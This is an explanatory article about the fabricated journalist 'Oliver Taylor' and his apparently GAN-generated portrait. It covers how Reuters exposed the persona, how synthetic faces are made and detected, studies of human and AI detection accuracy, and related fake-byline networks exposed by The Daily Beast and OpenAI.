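# "Oliver Taylor", the invented journalist with an AI-generated face

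## Who "Oliver Taylor" claimed to be and whom he accused

"Oliver Taylor" was the byline on about half a dozen opinion articles and blog posts that Jewish and Israeli news outlets published between December 2019 and the spring of 2020. In April 2020 Taylor called Mazen Masri, who teaches law in London, and his wife, the Palestinian rights campaigner Ryvka Barnard, "known terrorist sympathizers". They deny it, and Masri took his doubts about the author to the news agency Reuters. *Deepfake used to attack activist couple shows new disinformation frontier* (Satter, 2020) reported on 15 July 2020 that Taylor did not seem to exist and that six experts had found signs that his portrait was computer-generated. Reuters did not learn who had created him.

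Taylor was a persona, an identity that somebody invents, with a name, a biography and a photograph, and presents as a real person. A deepfake is media made or altered with deep learning, the technique behind modern image generators, so that it passes for real. Some people use the word only for imitations of real people. A pseudonym is a pen name that a real writer uses, whether or not the editor knows the writer's identity.

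Press coverage tended to conflate the invented journalist with his photograph. Inverse's *This journalist isn't real. His destructive stories are*, for example, calls Taylor himself a deepfake, though the word fits only his photograph. Satter's report doesn't suggest that software wrote the articles, so a person presumably did, and to that extent Taylor resembles a pseudonym. But unlike a writer who only withholds their real name, whoever ran Taylor also gave editors false information, including a university and a face.

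### A student with a short record

The picture of "Oliver Taylor" showed a man with brown eyes, light stubble and a slightly stiff smile. He was supposedly in his twenties and a student at the University of Birmingham in England. Online profiles said he had a traditional Jewish upbringing and loved coffee and politics. His profile on the question-and-answer site Quora, which Inverse found still online after he was exposed, described him as a 24-year-old "student, barista, and political activist" who worked on a master's degree in political science during the week and devoted his weekends to coffee. Editors received unsolicited emails from him offering articles and asking for no payment.

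The biography's modesty probably made it more useful, because nobody expects a 24-year-old student to have a long list of publications or a professional reputation that an editor might check. The Jewish upbringing suited the outlets he approached: The Jerusalem Post, The Times of Israel, the American Jewish newspaper The Algemeiner, and Arutz Sheva, an Israeli outlet also known as Israel National News. Satter says only that his writing before April 2020 showed an active interest in anti-Semitism and Jewish affairs. The articles drew little response on social media, and three of the four outlets have since taken his work down.

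Satter's report gives the beginning and end of the chronology. The April dates come from a statement by War on Want, the British anti-poverty charity where Barnard worked.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2019 | Taylor's first articles appear; he has no apparent online presence before them |
| March 2020 | Taylor is active on Quora for two days |
| 7 April 2020 | The Algemeiner publishes his article about Masri, Barnard and War on Want |
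| 19 April 2020 | Arutz Sheva publishes an article by him with similar allegations |
| 24 April 2020 | LatestLY, an Indian website, runs a further article without an author's name |
| 15 July 2020 | Reuters publishes its report on the persona |

War on Want lists the LatestLY article with the other two. Its subject and date suggest a connection, but they are not enough to attribute it to whoever wrote as Taylor.

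More than three months passed between Taylor's first articles and his attack on the couple. Civil Society's *Reuters uncovers deepfake journalist authoring articles about human rights charity* dates his articles to April 2020, which is right for the attacks but omits the earlier work. The gap bears on what the persona was for. According to JTA's *News outlets covering Israel found, again, to have run 'deepfake' op-eds*, Reuters concluded somebody had created Taylor in part to criticise Masri. Satter drew no such conclusion. An operator who had the couple in mind from the start might well have published innocuous pieces first to give the name a history, but the dates also fit an operator with broader political interests who came across Masri and Barnard in the spring.

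### The couple and the accusation

Masri, who teaches at City University, London, drew international attention in late 2018, when he helped launch a lawsuit in Israel against NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells governments software for breaking into smartphones. The plaintiffs were Mexican journalists and activists who alleged that the software had been used against them. Masri advised their lawyer, Alaa Mahajna. Barnard worked for Palestinian rights at War on Want, which also campaigns on workers' rights, food security and the arms trade.

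Taylor called the couple "known terrorist sympathizers" in The Algemeiner. Arutz Sheva also published the reference to terrorist sympathisers, but removed it after the couple complained. Both deny the charge, and War on Want called the articles false and defamatory. The accusation is hard to rebut because it alleges an attitude rather than an act they could show never took place, and "known" suggests that others have already settled the question.

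### The older allegations against War on Want

War on Want says the articles repeated allegations that UK Lawyers for Israel, a voluntary association of lawyers, and The Lawfare Project, an American think tank and litigation fund, had already made against the charity. The Lawfare Project (2018) announced in a press release of 4 September 2018 that the two groups had complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. They alleged that War on Want had links to terrorist organisations, including the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), which the United States and the European Union list as one. They also alleged that the charity had published misleading claims likely to stir up racial hatred.

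War on Want spent $713,800 of its roughly $2.4 million income in the year to March 2017 on "campaigns and policy", and a similar sum on fundraising. The complainants also argued that a substantial part of this spending might have paid for anti-Semitic propaganda, and that the Palestinian territories were not especially poor by world standards, so a charity for the relief of global poverty had no good reason to concentrate on them. War on Want replied that the complaint came from "vexatious and politically motivated campaigns" meant to silence human rights organisations, according to Civil Society's *Legal groups ask Commission to investigate War on Want over antisemitism* (2018).

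The allegations affected War on Want well before the regulator had finished considering them. The Lawfare Project's *PayPal drops War on Want* (2018) reports that PayPal stopped serving the charity after UK Lawyers for Israel told the company that the charity appeared to have close links to the PFLP. Liz McKean, a director at War on Want, told Civil Society that PayPal did this without notice on 29 September 2018, which disrupted the charity's handling of donations while staff looked for another provider.

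The Commission decided on 11 July 2019 that no further regulatory action was necessary. War on Want's *Charity Commission response to complaint by UK Lawyers for Israel* quotes the Commission as saying it had "not identified any issues that we need to take forward". In March 2019 the Commission had also rejected a separate complaint, made in 2015 by a group called Jewish Human Rights Watch.

War on Want and UK Lawyers for Israel read the Charity Commission's July decision differently. Asad Rehman, War on Want's executive director, said after the Reuters report that the Commission had "completely dismissed" the allegations because they were baseless. His claim is stronger than the sentence the charity quotes, since a regulator can find nothing to pursue without ruling on each factual claim. UK Lawyers for Israel later complained to Ofcom about a December 2020 Channel 4 News item in which Barnard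 spoke of the "chilling effect" of such complaints. In Ofcom's *Complaint by UK Lawyers For Israel about Channel 4 News* (2021), the group attributes the Charity Commission's decision to the Commission's own "inadequacy" and maintains that its case was sound. Ofcom did not uphold the complaint, but it was judging the fairness of a broadcast and had no reason to decide whether the original allegations were true.

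The dispute was real, with named organisations on both sides. But the Commission had closed the case almost nine months before The Algemeiner published Taylor's article. A writer could still disagree with the Commission, but should not have presented the allegations as established.

### False identities around the NSO lawsuit

Masri had dealt with invented people before. Associated Press' *Undercover spies caught fishing for anti-Israel remarks following Canadian sting* (2019) recounts those episodes in its description of approaches to six people who had worked on NSO or written about it.

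On 26 November 2018 Mahajna, the lawyer in the Israeli case, heard from a "Marwan Al Haj" of Lyndon Partners, supposedly a Swedish wealth management firm. Al Haj said he had a rich client who wanted to recover family land. He was evasive about the client and seemed unwilling to provide paperwork, then offered Mahajna a free trip to London without asking whether the case could be won. Ten days later a "Cristian Ortega" offered Masri a seat on the advisory board of APOL Consulting, in Zurich. Masri grew suspicious when he looked at the firm's website, because consultancies sell their staff's expertise and he expected to see names, faces and qualifications. He declined, but Ortega still pressed him to meet in London, "no strings attached of course".

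The others had more contact with the people who approached them. Christiana Markou, who represented plaintiffs in a related case in Cyprus, flew to London at the expense of a supposed Hong Kong investor, who talked about a lecture he wanted her to give and then asked who was funding her lawsuit. Eyad Hamid, a journalist who had written about NSO, went to two hotel meetings. Two researchers at Citizen Lab, a Toronto group whose reports on NSO's spyware were the basis for the lawsuits, were also approached. One of them, John Scott-Railton, invited reporters to interrupt his lunch with a man calling himself Michel Lambert. Israeli television and The New York Times soon identified the man as Aharon Almog-Assouline, a former Israeli security official.

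Associated Press reporters searched company registries and a database of some 300 million firms, and visited the supposed offices, but found no trace of the companies. The websites and email signatures followed the same patterns, which suggested a single operation. Who paid for it remained unclear. NSO said it had nothing to do with the approaches "either directly or indirectly". *Spies Reportedly Tried to Discredit Critics of Controversial Israeli Spyware Firm* (Sherman, 2019) quotes a statement in which the company called the lawsuits "an empty PR stunt".

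Suspicion also fell on Black Cube, an Israeli private investigation firm. Israel's Channel 12 claimed that Black Cube had been looking into the lawsuits, and broadcast secretly shot footage of Markou and Hamid. Before the broadcast, NSO had denied hiring the firm, and Black Cube had told the Associated Press, in a letter about the Citizen Lab approaches, that it "had nothing to do with these alleged events". Almog-Assouline denied working for Black Cube. The reporters found no conclusive evidence of who employed the operatives.

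No published evidence ties any of this to Oliver Taylor. In both cases somebody used a false identity against Masri, but the methods had little in common. The operatives of 2018 and 2019 were real people who sought meetings, and their targets said they tried to elicit racist or anti-Israel remarks and details of the lawsuits. Taylor published accusations and is not reported to have asked Masri for anything. War on Want said the accusations drew on the dispute over the charity, which was Barnard's field and had no connection with NSO. Someone hostile to the couple could have been motivated by either dispute or by something else.

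### How Masri came to doubt the photograph

The charge puzzled Masri and Barnard, and they could not see why a university student would single them out. Masri told Satter that when he looked up Taylor's profile photograph, something about the young man's face "seemed off", though he could not say what.

He alerted Reuters. In early 2019 he had also written to the Associated Press about Ortega and Al Haj, within hours of its first story on the Citizen Lab approaches. He could point then to a consultancy that showed no consultants, but this time he had only a suspicion about a photograph. He was also not a neutral judge, because the man supposedly pictured had just accused him of sympathy with terrorists. Reuters showed the photograph to experts in image forensics, who had no stake in the quarrel, and asked the University of Birmingham about Taylor, its supposed student. The university could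 find no record of him.

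## Testing whether the photograph shows a real person

A synthetic face is a computer-generated portrait of a person who does not exist. In 2020, these portraits usually came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. That training method caused the faults that made the portraits recognizable as synthetic.

### How a GAN makes a face

One of the two networks, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, scores a mix of generated images and real photographs as real or fake. Training repeatedly adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. St. Cloud State University's *recognizing deepfake* (2020) quotes the visual guide that Reuters published with Satter's story, which describes a generator producing "millions of attempts at a face" until the discriminator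 can't tell them from real photographs. Nobody gives the generator rules about anatomy or clothes. It learns to correct only the kinds of mistakes that the discriminator detects, so others can remain in the finished image.

The best-known face website of the time ran on StyleGAN, which came from the chipmaker Nvidia. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained it on 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. To make a face, StyleGAN draws 512 random numbers, and an eight-layer network converts them into a second set of 512 that determines what the face will look like. A further network starts from a 4-by-4 grid, the same for every face, and enlarges it in stages to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At each stage it works on many intermediate grids of values, called feature maps, and changes every value x in a map to

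x′ = s × (x − μ) / σ + b

where μ and σ are the map's mean and standard deviation, and s and b are a scale and a shift computed from the second set of numbers. At the coarse stages s and b control pose, face shape, hairstyle and glasses. In the middle they control smaller features and whether the eyes are open, and at the end mostly colour. Random noise added at every stage settles details such as where each hair or bit of stubble falls.

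Training took about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors, but Nvidia published the trained networks, so others could generate faces without repeating it. The software engineer Phillip Wang used the technology to build a web page called This Person Does Not Exist. Paez, in *'This Person Does Not Exist' Creator Reveals His Site's Creepy Origin Story*, explains that the page rendered a new portrait each time a visitor refreshed it. Visitors couldn't specify what they wanted, but someone who needed a young man with stubble could keep refreshing until one appeared. According to *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025), a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the site became the preferred source of faces for fake accounts.

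### Why the portraits had faults

Before training, Nvidia's researchers used software to align and crop the Flickr portraits. The discriminator therefore never saw a real face that was off-centre, and the generator learned to put the eyes at nearly the same place in every image. NPR (2022) describes how the researcher Renée DiResta used this clue when she saw a LinkedIn message from a "Keenan Ramsey", whose eyes were right in the middle of the picture. Ramsey also wore only one earring, and bits of her hair vanished and reappeared. Eye position is a weak clue by itself, because a photographer may centre a genuine headshot the same way and the owner of a fake can crop it differently.

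Backgrounds broke down because the training data held few examples of any one thing. Aligned faces closely resemble one another, but behind them may be a tree, a kitchen or somebody's shoulder. Karras and colleagues acknowledge that a generator is likely to have difficulty with whatever is rare in its training data. They could improve the average picture by moving the second set of numbers closer to its mean, which gives more typical faces but less variety. *Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*, Which Face Is Real?'s guide to StyleGAN's errors, shows backgrounds that break up into cubist shapes or contain deformed people beside the subject.

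The same guide lists collars that differ from left to right, unmatched earrings, lopsided glasses and extra front teeth. Clothes and jewellery vary far more than noses do, and they have to match across the picture. A collar can look plausible on each side of the neck even when the two sides couldn't belong to the same garment. Ears probably came out badly in part because hair and jewellery cover them in so many different ways.

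Some of these clues were already disappearing when Taylor began to write. The first StyleGAN often left shiny blobs that looked like water splashes on an old print, and Which Face Is Real? said that future versions would probably not have them. *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains that StyleGAN2 removed the blobs by changing how the generator normalised its feature maps.

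### What the experts found in Taylor's picture

All six experts Satter interviewed said the picture had the characteristics of a deepfake, but the report quotes only one of them on specific faults. Hany Farid, a pioneer of image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, called the distorted background "a tell-tale sign of a synthesized image" and noticed "a few glitches around his neck and collar". Mario Klingemann, an artist who regularly works with such images, said it had "all the hallmarks" and that he was "100 percent sure".

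The experts were very likely right. The faults Farid named were well documented and appeared where a GAN tends to fail. But all six experts may have relied on the same faults, so their opinions can't be counted as six independent tests, and an editor can't learn from Klingemann's certainty how often such judgements are wrong.

Cyabra, an Israeli company that specialises in detecting these images, also ran the portrait through an algorithm and produced a heat map, a copy of the picture in which colours mark the areas that the software finds suspicious. According to the caption in Satter's report, the map "highlights areas of suspected computer manipulation", and the inconsistencies were one of several indicators the experts used. A map like this can direct an examiner to a particular ear or patch of background, but it doesn't explain what is wrong there, and its colours don't show the probability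 that the picture is fake. An unmarked area can't be counted as genuine either, because a GAN generates the whole portrait. Satter's report gives no error rate for the algorithm, and to judge how much weight the map deserves, a reader would need to see what the algorithm does with ordinary photographs, including some that are retouched or heavily compressed.

*Deepfakes or not* (2020), an analysis by the security company Malwarebytes, says that the Reuters guide separated Taylor's head from the background to make the distortions easier to see.

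### Why a search for copies finds nothing

Reverse image search looks for other copies of a picture online. It works well against an impostor who has stolen a photograph, because it may lead to the real owner's profile or a stock agency. A newly generated face has no earlier copy to find. Dan Brahmy of Cyabra told Satter that investigators were "searching for a needle in a haystack – except the needle doesn't exist."

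Image searches had failed in 2019 to find the photograph from a LinkedIn profile in the name of Katie Jones. She claimed to be a Russia and Eurasia fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and had connected with many people in and around government. A British specialist on the Russian military distrusted her invitation and searched for her photograph, then asked Munira Mustaffa, a counter-intelligence analyst, for help. Neither found anything. Mustaffa says in Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes and LinkedIn* (2019) that they were already sure Jones did not exist, because she had no publications in a small field, and CSIS confirmed it.

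Mustaffa kept returning to the photograph of Jones because it seemed odd that such a polished portrait had no history online. She noticed a blurred earlobe, a halo around the hair and a background that looked stretched. She then generated about half a dozen faces on This Person Does Not Exist, noted the faults they had in common and found all of them in Jones's picture. Jones's biography had already revealed the fake before the photograph confirmed it, whereas suspicion of Taylor began with his photograph.

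An empty search result is therefore weak evidence either way, because a synthetic face and a new photograph of a shy student could both produce one. Ghahramani, a technology consultant, proposed in VentureBeat that face-generating websites store their output publicly so that search engines could index it. Malwarebytes reports that the creator of the site that probably supplied Taylor's face was considering other measures, such as blocking downloads or placing every head in front of an obviously false background like outer space. Any of these measures might have caught a careless operator, but they would not have affected someone who ran Nvidia's published code at home.

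### Did the face matter, and was it a deepfake?

Malwarebytes argues that whoever ran the Taylor persona probably took the portrait from a free website without much thought. It treats the picture as secondary to the articles and suggests that a stolen photograph of a model would have worked almost as well, though investigators could have traced it more easily. The operator's use of a free website is plausible, given how little effort it required. But the analysis first says the operator "may well" have done this and later treats it as established, and nobody has shown which site the image came from. The picture also seems to have mattered to the outcome, since it led Masri to contact Reuters, and a persona with no photograph might have lasted longer.

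Malwarebytes also describes the argument for reserving the word "deepfake" for imitations of real people, such as a video of a film star saying something they never said. StyleGAN draws on thousands of faces but does not depict any of those people. Some critics add that the label gives the technology too much credit, because the fakery did not make Taylor effective. Malwarebytes replies that "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake", so it covers both imitations and invented faces, and that nobody can judge the technique by its failures because successful fakes go unnoticed.

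The meaning of "deepfake" has not settled since. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) define a deepfake broadly, as anything that complex computation produces with minimal human supervision and that falsely represents reality, though they concede that others may contest this definition. Three years later, DFRLab discusses synthetic profile pictures separately and keeps "deepfake" for media that show individuals doing things that never happened. The narrow definition is useful because it keeps attention on the person whose likeness somebody has taken, but Taylor's portrait had no such victim. The words published under it harmed Masri and Barnard, and an editor would need to make the same checks under either definition.

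### What viewers can see now

Practised observers at the time thought GAN faces were easy to spot. The person who wrote both Malwarebytes articles once picked the real face on Which Face Is Real? 50 times in a row. Ordinary viewers did much worse. Bray and colleagues showed 280 people 20 portraits each, drawn from 50 StyleGAN2 faces and 50 real ones, and the participants were right 62% of the time. Advice about typical faults made no significant difference, and participants' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. However, the real portraits came from Nvidia's aligned Flickr collection, so participants could not have used the position of the eyes to tell real faces from generated ones.

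Natural ability also matters. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that 283 people with exceptional face recognition skills were better at identifying GAN portraits than 381 people with typical skills.

These studies tested a technology that is no longer dominant. Newer generators include diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a written description. DFRLab found that Midjourney, a popular diffusion model, could draw symmetrical glasses and believable settings, and that clothing had improved. Eye position is also no longer a useful clue, because users can now ask for any pose or framing. The signs that remained in 2025 were subtler: skin without blemishes, studio lighting, a painting-like finish, inconsistent patterns in fabric,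 and sometimes bad hands or misspelled text, though the text was already improving. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT Image2 and Google's Nano Banana2, both newer generators, have made clear progress with text, and that looking for obvious artifacts is no longer enough.

Two recent experiments on portraits reached very different results. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people to judge 20 pictures each, half of them real and half from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%. People did better on computers than on phones, where accuracy was about 80% for ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88% for Imagen 3's. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran a similar test with Midjourney version 7, and 165 people averaged 54%, barely better than guessing.

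The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. Kim and Kim made one portrait of each real face with each generator, and gave participants four practice pictures with the answers. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Someone inventing a contributor needs only one good portrait and can choose it the same way, so the lower figure is the safer guide for an editor. Pavão's participants did better when they took longer over a picture, but they beat chance only when they took more than ten seconds.

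Old advice may even mislead people. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from the larger experiment in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They found that people who said they had looked at skin texture did somewhat better, while those who said they had relied on the eyes did worse. Accuracy fell with age, from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties.

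Asking for a second photograph no longer helps much either. When Which Face Is Real? opened in February 2019, its creators thought this would work for a year or two, because StyleGAN could not generate a second image of the same invented person. Within three months, researchers at Samsung could animate a face from a single image. Midjourney can now show the same invented person in front of the Eiffel Tower and then Big Ben. Reused faces can expose fake accounts, but an editor with a single unknown contributor has nothing to compare. DFRLab examined more than 100 fake accounts in an influence operation (an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it) and found slight variations of the same faces on several of them.

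### What software can detect now

General-purpose AI models have become better than most people at this task, at least on one set of pictures. Kim and colleagues gave 19 models 198 portraits from the earlier experiment, of which 66 were real photographs and 132 were synthetic versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 92.8%, with real and synthetic pictures weighted equally. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every synthetic face but also misclassified 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated.

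The models' answers were less stable than those scores suggest. Each model saw four labelled examples before the test, and when the test was repeated with different examples, about a quarter of its verdicts changed at least once, partly through random variation. Their explanations were little help. A model that mentioned overly smooth skin had usually called the picture synthetic, whether or not it was, so the phrase mostly restated the verdict and an editor shouldn't treat it as a forensic finding.

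The synthetic portraits in that test dated from July 2025. Specialised detectors have trouble with newer generators, although the available benchmarks cover images of all kinds, not only faces. *AIGI-26* (2026) reports accuracies between 47% and 80% on pictures from GPT-Image 2, and between 46% and 63% on Nano Banana 2. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a dozen detectors range from 49% to 76% on GPT-Image-2 and from 28% to 95% on Nano Banana Pro. One of them, B-Free, scored 93% on Nano Banana Pro images as supplied but 72% on GPT-Image-2. *DailyBench* (2026) also records higher accuracy on two older generators than on several recent ones. An editor rarely knows which program made a suspicious portrait, so can't tell which of these figures applies.

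A watermark gives a firmer answer where one exists. Google embeds an invisible signal, SynthID, in images from its AI programs, and its Gemini assistant can check for it. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Dispatch* warns that heavy filters, or photographing the image on a screen, can limit the check. Finding the signal is strong evidence that Google's software made or altered the picture, but if the check doesn't find it, a generator that doesn't use SynthID could still have made the picture.

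### False alarms among honest contributors

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when synthetic faces are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 unknown writers send an editor their photographs and 10 of them use synthetic faces. A detector that catches 90% of synthetic faces and wrongly flags 5% of genuine photographs would flag 9 of the 10 synthetic faces and about 50 of the 990 genuine photographs. About 15% of its flags would be correct.

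The table compares this with the error rates Kim and colleagues measured. GPT-5.6 Sol identified about 87% of the synthetic portraits and misjudged one of the 66 real ones.

| Error rates applied to the 1,000 writers | Synthetic faces caught, of 10 | Real photographs flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illustrative detector | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 9 | about 15 | 37% |
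| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | about 225 | 4% |

The two models differ by about one in the number of synthetic faces they catch, and by about 210 in the number of honest writers they wrongly flag. GPT-5.6 Sol's single mistake among 66 photographs is also too little to establish a false-alarm rate, since two more mistakes would have tripled it.

All three rows assume that one writer in a hundred uses a synthetic face, but nobody knows the true proportion. If an editor has other reasons to doubt a contributor, a flag is much more likely to be correct. Among 1,000 contributors of whom half used synthetic faces, the illustrative detector would flag 475, 450 of them correctly. The detector is therefore much more useful as a second check on a contributor an editor already doubts than as a filter for everyone who writes in.

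Correctly flagging a photograph as synthetic doesn't prove that the contributor is invented. "Ali Chenrose", who co-wrote DFRLab's report on synthetic profile photographs, uses that pen name for personal safety. A real writer in that position might well use a synthetic face to avoid recognition, and an editor who treated the flag as proof would turn away a real contributor.

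## Testing whether the writer exists and who is behind him

A real person can use a synthetic portrait, so Reuters also checked what Taylor had told editors about himself. These checks needed no special software. Reporters asked his university about him, called his phone number, wrote to his email address and looked for traces of him online.

### Four checks and their innocent explanations

The University of Birmingham said it could not find "any record of this individual using these details". The answer shows that no student matched the biography as given, but the search might have missed a student who had enrolled under another name. This is still the most informative of the four results in Satter's report, because the university keeps its own list of students and had nothing to gain from answering either way.

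Calls to the UK number that Taylor had given editors reached an automated error message. Invented people often have dead phone numbers, but a real student could also have changed provider or mistyped a digit. The number may also have worked when Taylor first supplied it.

Messages to Taylor's Gmail address went unanswered. This is the weakest result, since many real people ignore reporters. But someone was paying attention to his articles, because when The Algemeiner and The Times of Israel took them down, Taylor emailed both to protest.

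Finally, Reuters looked for Taylor's online footprint. He appeared to have none before his first articles in late December 2019, and little afterwards except the articles themselves and two days of activity on Quora. Some people keep their accounts private or use nicknames, and "Oliver Taylor" is a common enough English name that the right one could be hard to find. But having no earlier online history is odder for someone who sends opinion articles to newspapers than for most students, because people who want to publish their views have often expressed them publicly before.

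### Why the results are stronger together

Each result has an innocent explanation, but a genuine Oliver Taylor would have needed all of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of genuine student writers would be missing from their university's records under the details they gave, 10% would have a dead phone number, 40% would ignore a reporter and 10% would have no visible past online. If these failures were unrelated, the share of genuine writers who failed all four checks would be

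0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. An invented student would fail all four most of the time.

The failures are related, however. A writer who uses a pen name will be missing from both the university's records and the internet for the same reason, and may avoid reporters too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 genuine contributors use a pen name without telling the editor, and 30 of those 100 fail every check. Only about two of the other 9,900 would, so almost every honest writer who failed would be using a pen name. The four results are therefore very strong evidence that the writer is not a student really called Oliver Taylor, but much weaker evidence that he is not a real person using a pen name.

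An editor can test the second possibility by asking the writer to prove who they are in confidence. Taylor protested after The Times of Israel removed his work, but Miriam Herschlag, its opinion editor, rebuffed him after he failed to prove his identity. The removal had given him a reason to cooperate. A frightened writer might still have refused, but by this point nobody had confirmed any part of Taylor's biography, and the face was very probably synthetic.

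### "A totally untraceable identity"

An investigator can show that a persona is false by showing that its claims fail, but evidence such as a missing student record doesn't establish who created or paid for the persona. Attribution requires evidence that connects it to a particular person or organisation, such as a payment, a login record or a witness. Satter wrote that Reuters did not know who was behind Taylor, and his report names no suspect.

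Dan Brahmy, whose company Cyabra had analysed the portrait, told Satter that such images can help build "a totally untraceable identity". Cyabra sells detection, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that the face is the dangerous part. Brahmy could still be right, but his claim doesn't distinguish between exposing a persona and finding its operator.

A synthetic face mainly makes a fake writer harder to expose, because the face has no real owner for an investigator to find. A week before the Reuters report, The Daily Beast exposed a columnist called "Raphael Badani". His pictures had been stolen from the blog of Barry Dadon, a San Diego businessman, and from the Facebook page of Dadon's wife. Finding Dadon proved that Badani was a fake, but it did not reveal who had stolen the pictures.

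Free email and distance probably did more to protect whoever ran Taylor. Editors never had to meet him, and they didn't need his bank details because he wanted no payment. By contrast, the man who had lunch with Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton had to show his real face, and journalists soon identified him.

Brahmy's "totally" is also too strong. Google would normally have some record of how the operator signed in to the Gmail account, and a phone company may have had one for the number. The operator could have disguised those traces, and reporters have no power to demand them. Taylor was untraceable with a newsroom's means, but not necessarily to someone with access to those records.

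### How The Daily Beast linked 19 personas

Badani belonged to a network of at least 19 personas that had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications over about a year. The articles praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a harder line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Marc Owen Jones, an academic in Qatar who studies online manipulation, first noticed suspicious posts by some of the personas.

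The operators flipped the stolen photographs left to right and cropped them, which made the originals hard to find with an ordinary reverse image search. Anyone who suspects this can flip a picture back and search again. A few of the other portraits appeared to be AI-generated. "Joseph Labba" had an unusually smooth left ear and three badly fitting teeth where an analyst expected four, and a dentist thought one of the teeth did not look real. When The Daily Beast overlaid the portraits of "Lisa Moore" and "Joyce Toledano", the eyes, mouths and eyebrows lined up almost perfectly, as one would expect from a generator trained on aligned faces.

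The biographies were easier to disprove than Taylor's because they made bolder claims. "Cindy Xi" claimed a doctorate from the National University of Singapore, which could not find her in the department's records. "Navid Barani" claimed a degree from James Madison University in Virginia, but a search of a national database of American students found no match. "Amani Shahan" claimed to ghostwrite for The Daily Beast itself, which employs no ghostwriters and had never published anyone of that name.

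These findings discredited the personas one at a time. Their behaviour was the main link between them. They generally wrote for two websites, The Arab Eye and Persia Now, had Twitter accounts that dated from March or April 2020, and linked to or promoted one another's work. Both websites were registered on the same day in February 2020 and shared an internet address, several encryption certificates and a Google Analytics account.

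The analytics account is the best of these technical links. A site owner who uses Google Analytics to count visitors adds code with an account identifier to the site's pages. Two sites with the same identifier send their figures to the same account, so whoever controls that account is probably involved in both. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, because hosting companies often put unrelated customers on one machine.

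The Daily Beast did not establish who ran or paid for the network, although the links suggested common control of the websites and the articles' politics suggested who might welcome them. Jones called it propaganda "of unknown provenance".

A lone persona gives investigators far less to compare than a group of nineteen, which forms 171 pairs, any of which may share a photograph, a phrase or a registration date. Taylor had no known website of his own and no known colleagues to promote him, so Reuters had to check him against outside records. Those records could show that he was fake, but there was no reason to expect them to contain anything about his operator.

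### "Bogus Bylines" and the persona with a past

Searching for a footprint worked on Taylor because nobody had built one for him. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a more thorough campaign, which the company named "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI had banned the group of ChatGPT accounts behind it, which originated in Iran.

The operators wrote as seven invented journalists, among them Ervin B. Hoskins and Michael Harrison. Most claimed to be American, though Noah Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand. OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles in roughly a dozen outlets, or about 14 per persona, compared with about five in The Daily Beast's network. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), and appeared more often after the war between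 the United States and Iran began. International Policy Digest, a foreign affairs website, published work from both networks.

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to prepare a submission. They gave it an English draft, asked it to judge the text against a particular outlet's guidelines, approved its suggested revisions, and then asked for a covering email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote Harrison's professional biography. Harrison had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook, and Hoskins had profiles on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. An editor who searched for either man could have found earlier articles, a biography and several accounts that seemed to confirm it.

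Hoskins would therefore have passed the test that exposed Taylor, but all of that evidence came from one source. The operators wrote the articles and ran the profiles, and each piece an editor accepted made the next editor's search more reassuring. Traces of a person are much stronger evidence when other people made them, for example when a university lists the person as a graduate or a former colleague mentions them.

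The extra profiles also gave the operators more chances to make mistakes. X's public information about Hoskins's account showed that it connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram's placed his account in Iran, although his biography described him as an American freelance writer. Meta removed the Instagram account in August 2026. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that Harrison's name had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. An editor could have checked the location labels without OpenAI's help, but would first have needed a reason to doubt a writer whose search results looked normal.

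### What OpenAI could see

Editors received polished English from what seemed to be seven unrelated people, but OpenAI could see from its records of ChatGPT use that a single cluster of accounts was preparing work for all of them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the users wrote their prompts mainly in Persian and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which conceal a user's location. They also had ChatGPT draft internal reports on the campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026) that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce such authentic English a few years ago. Awkward prose is therefore a poor warning sign now.

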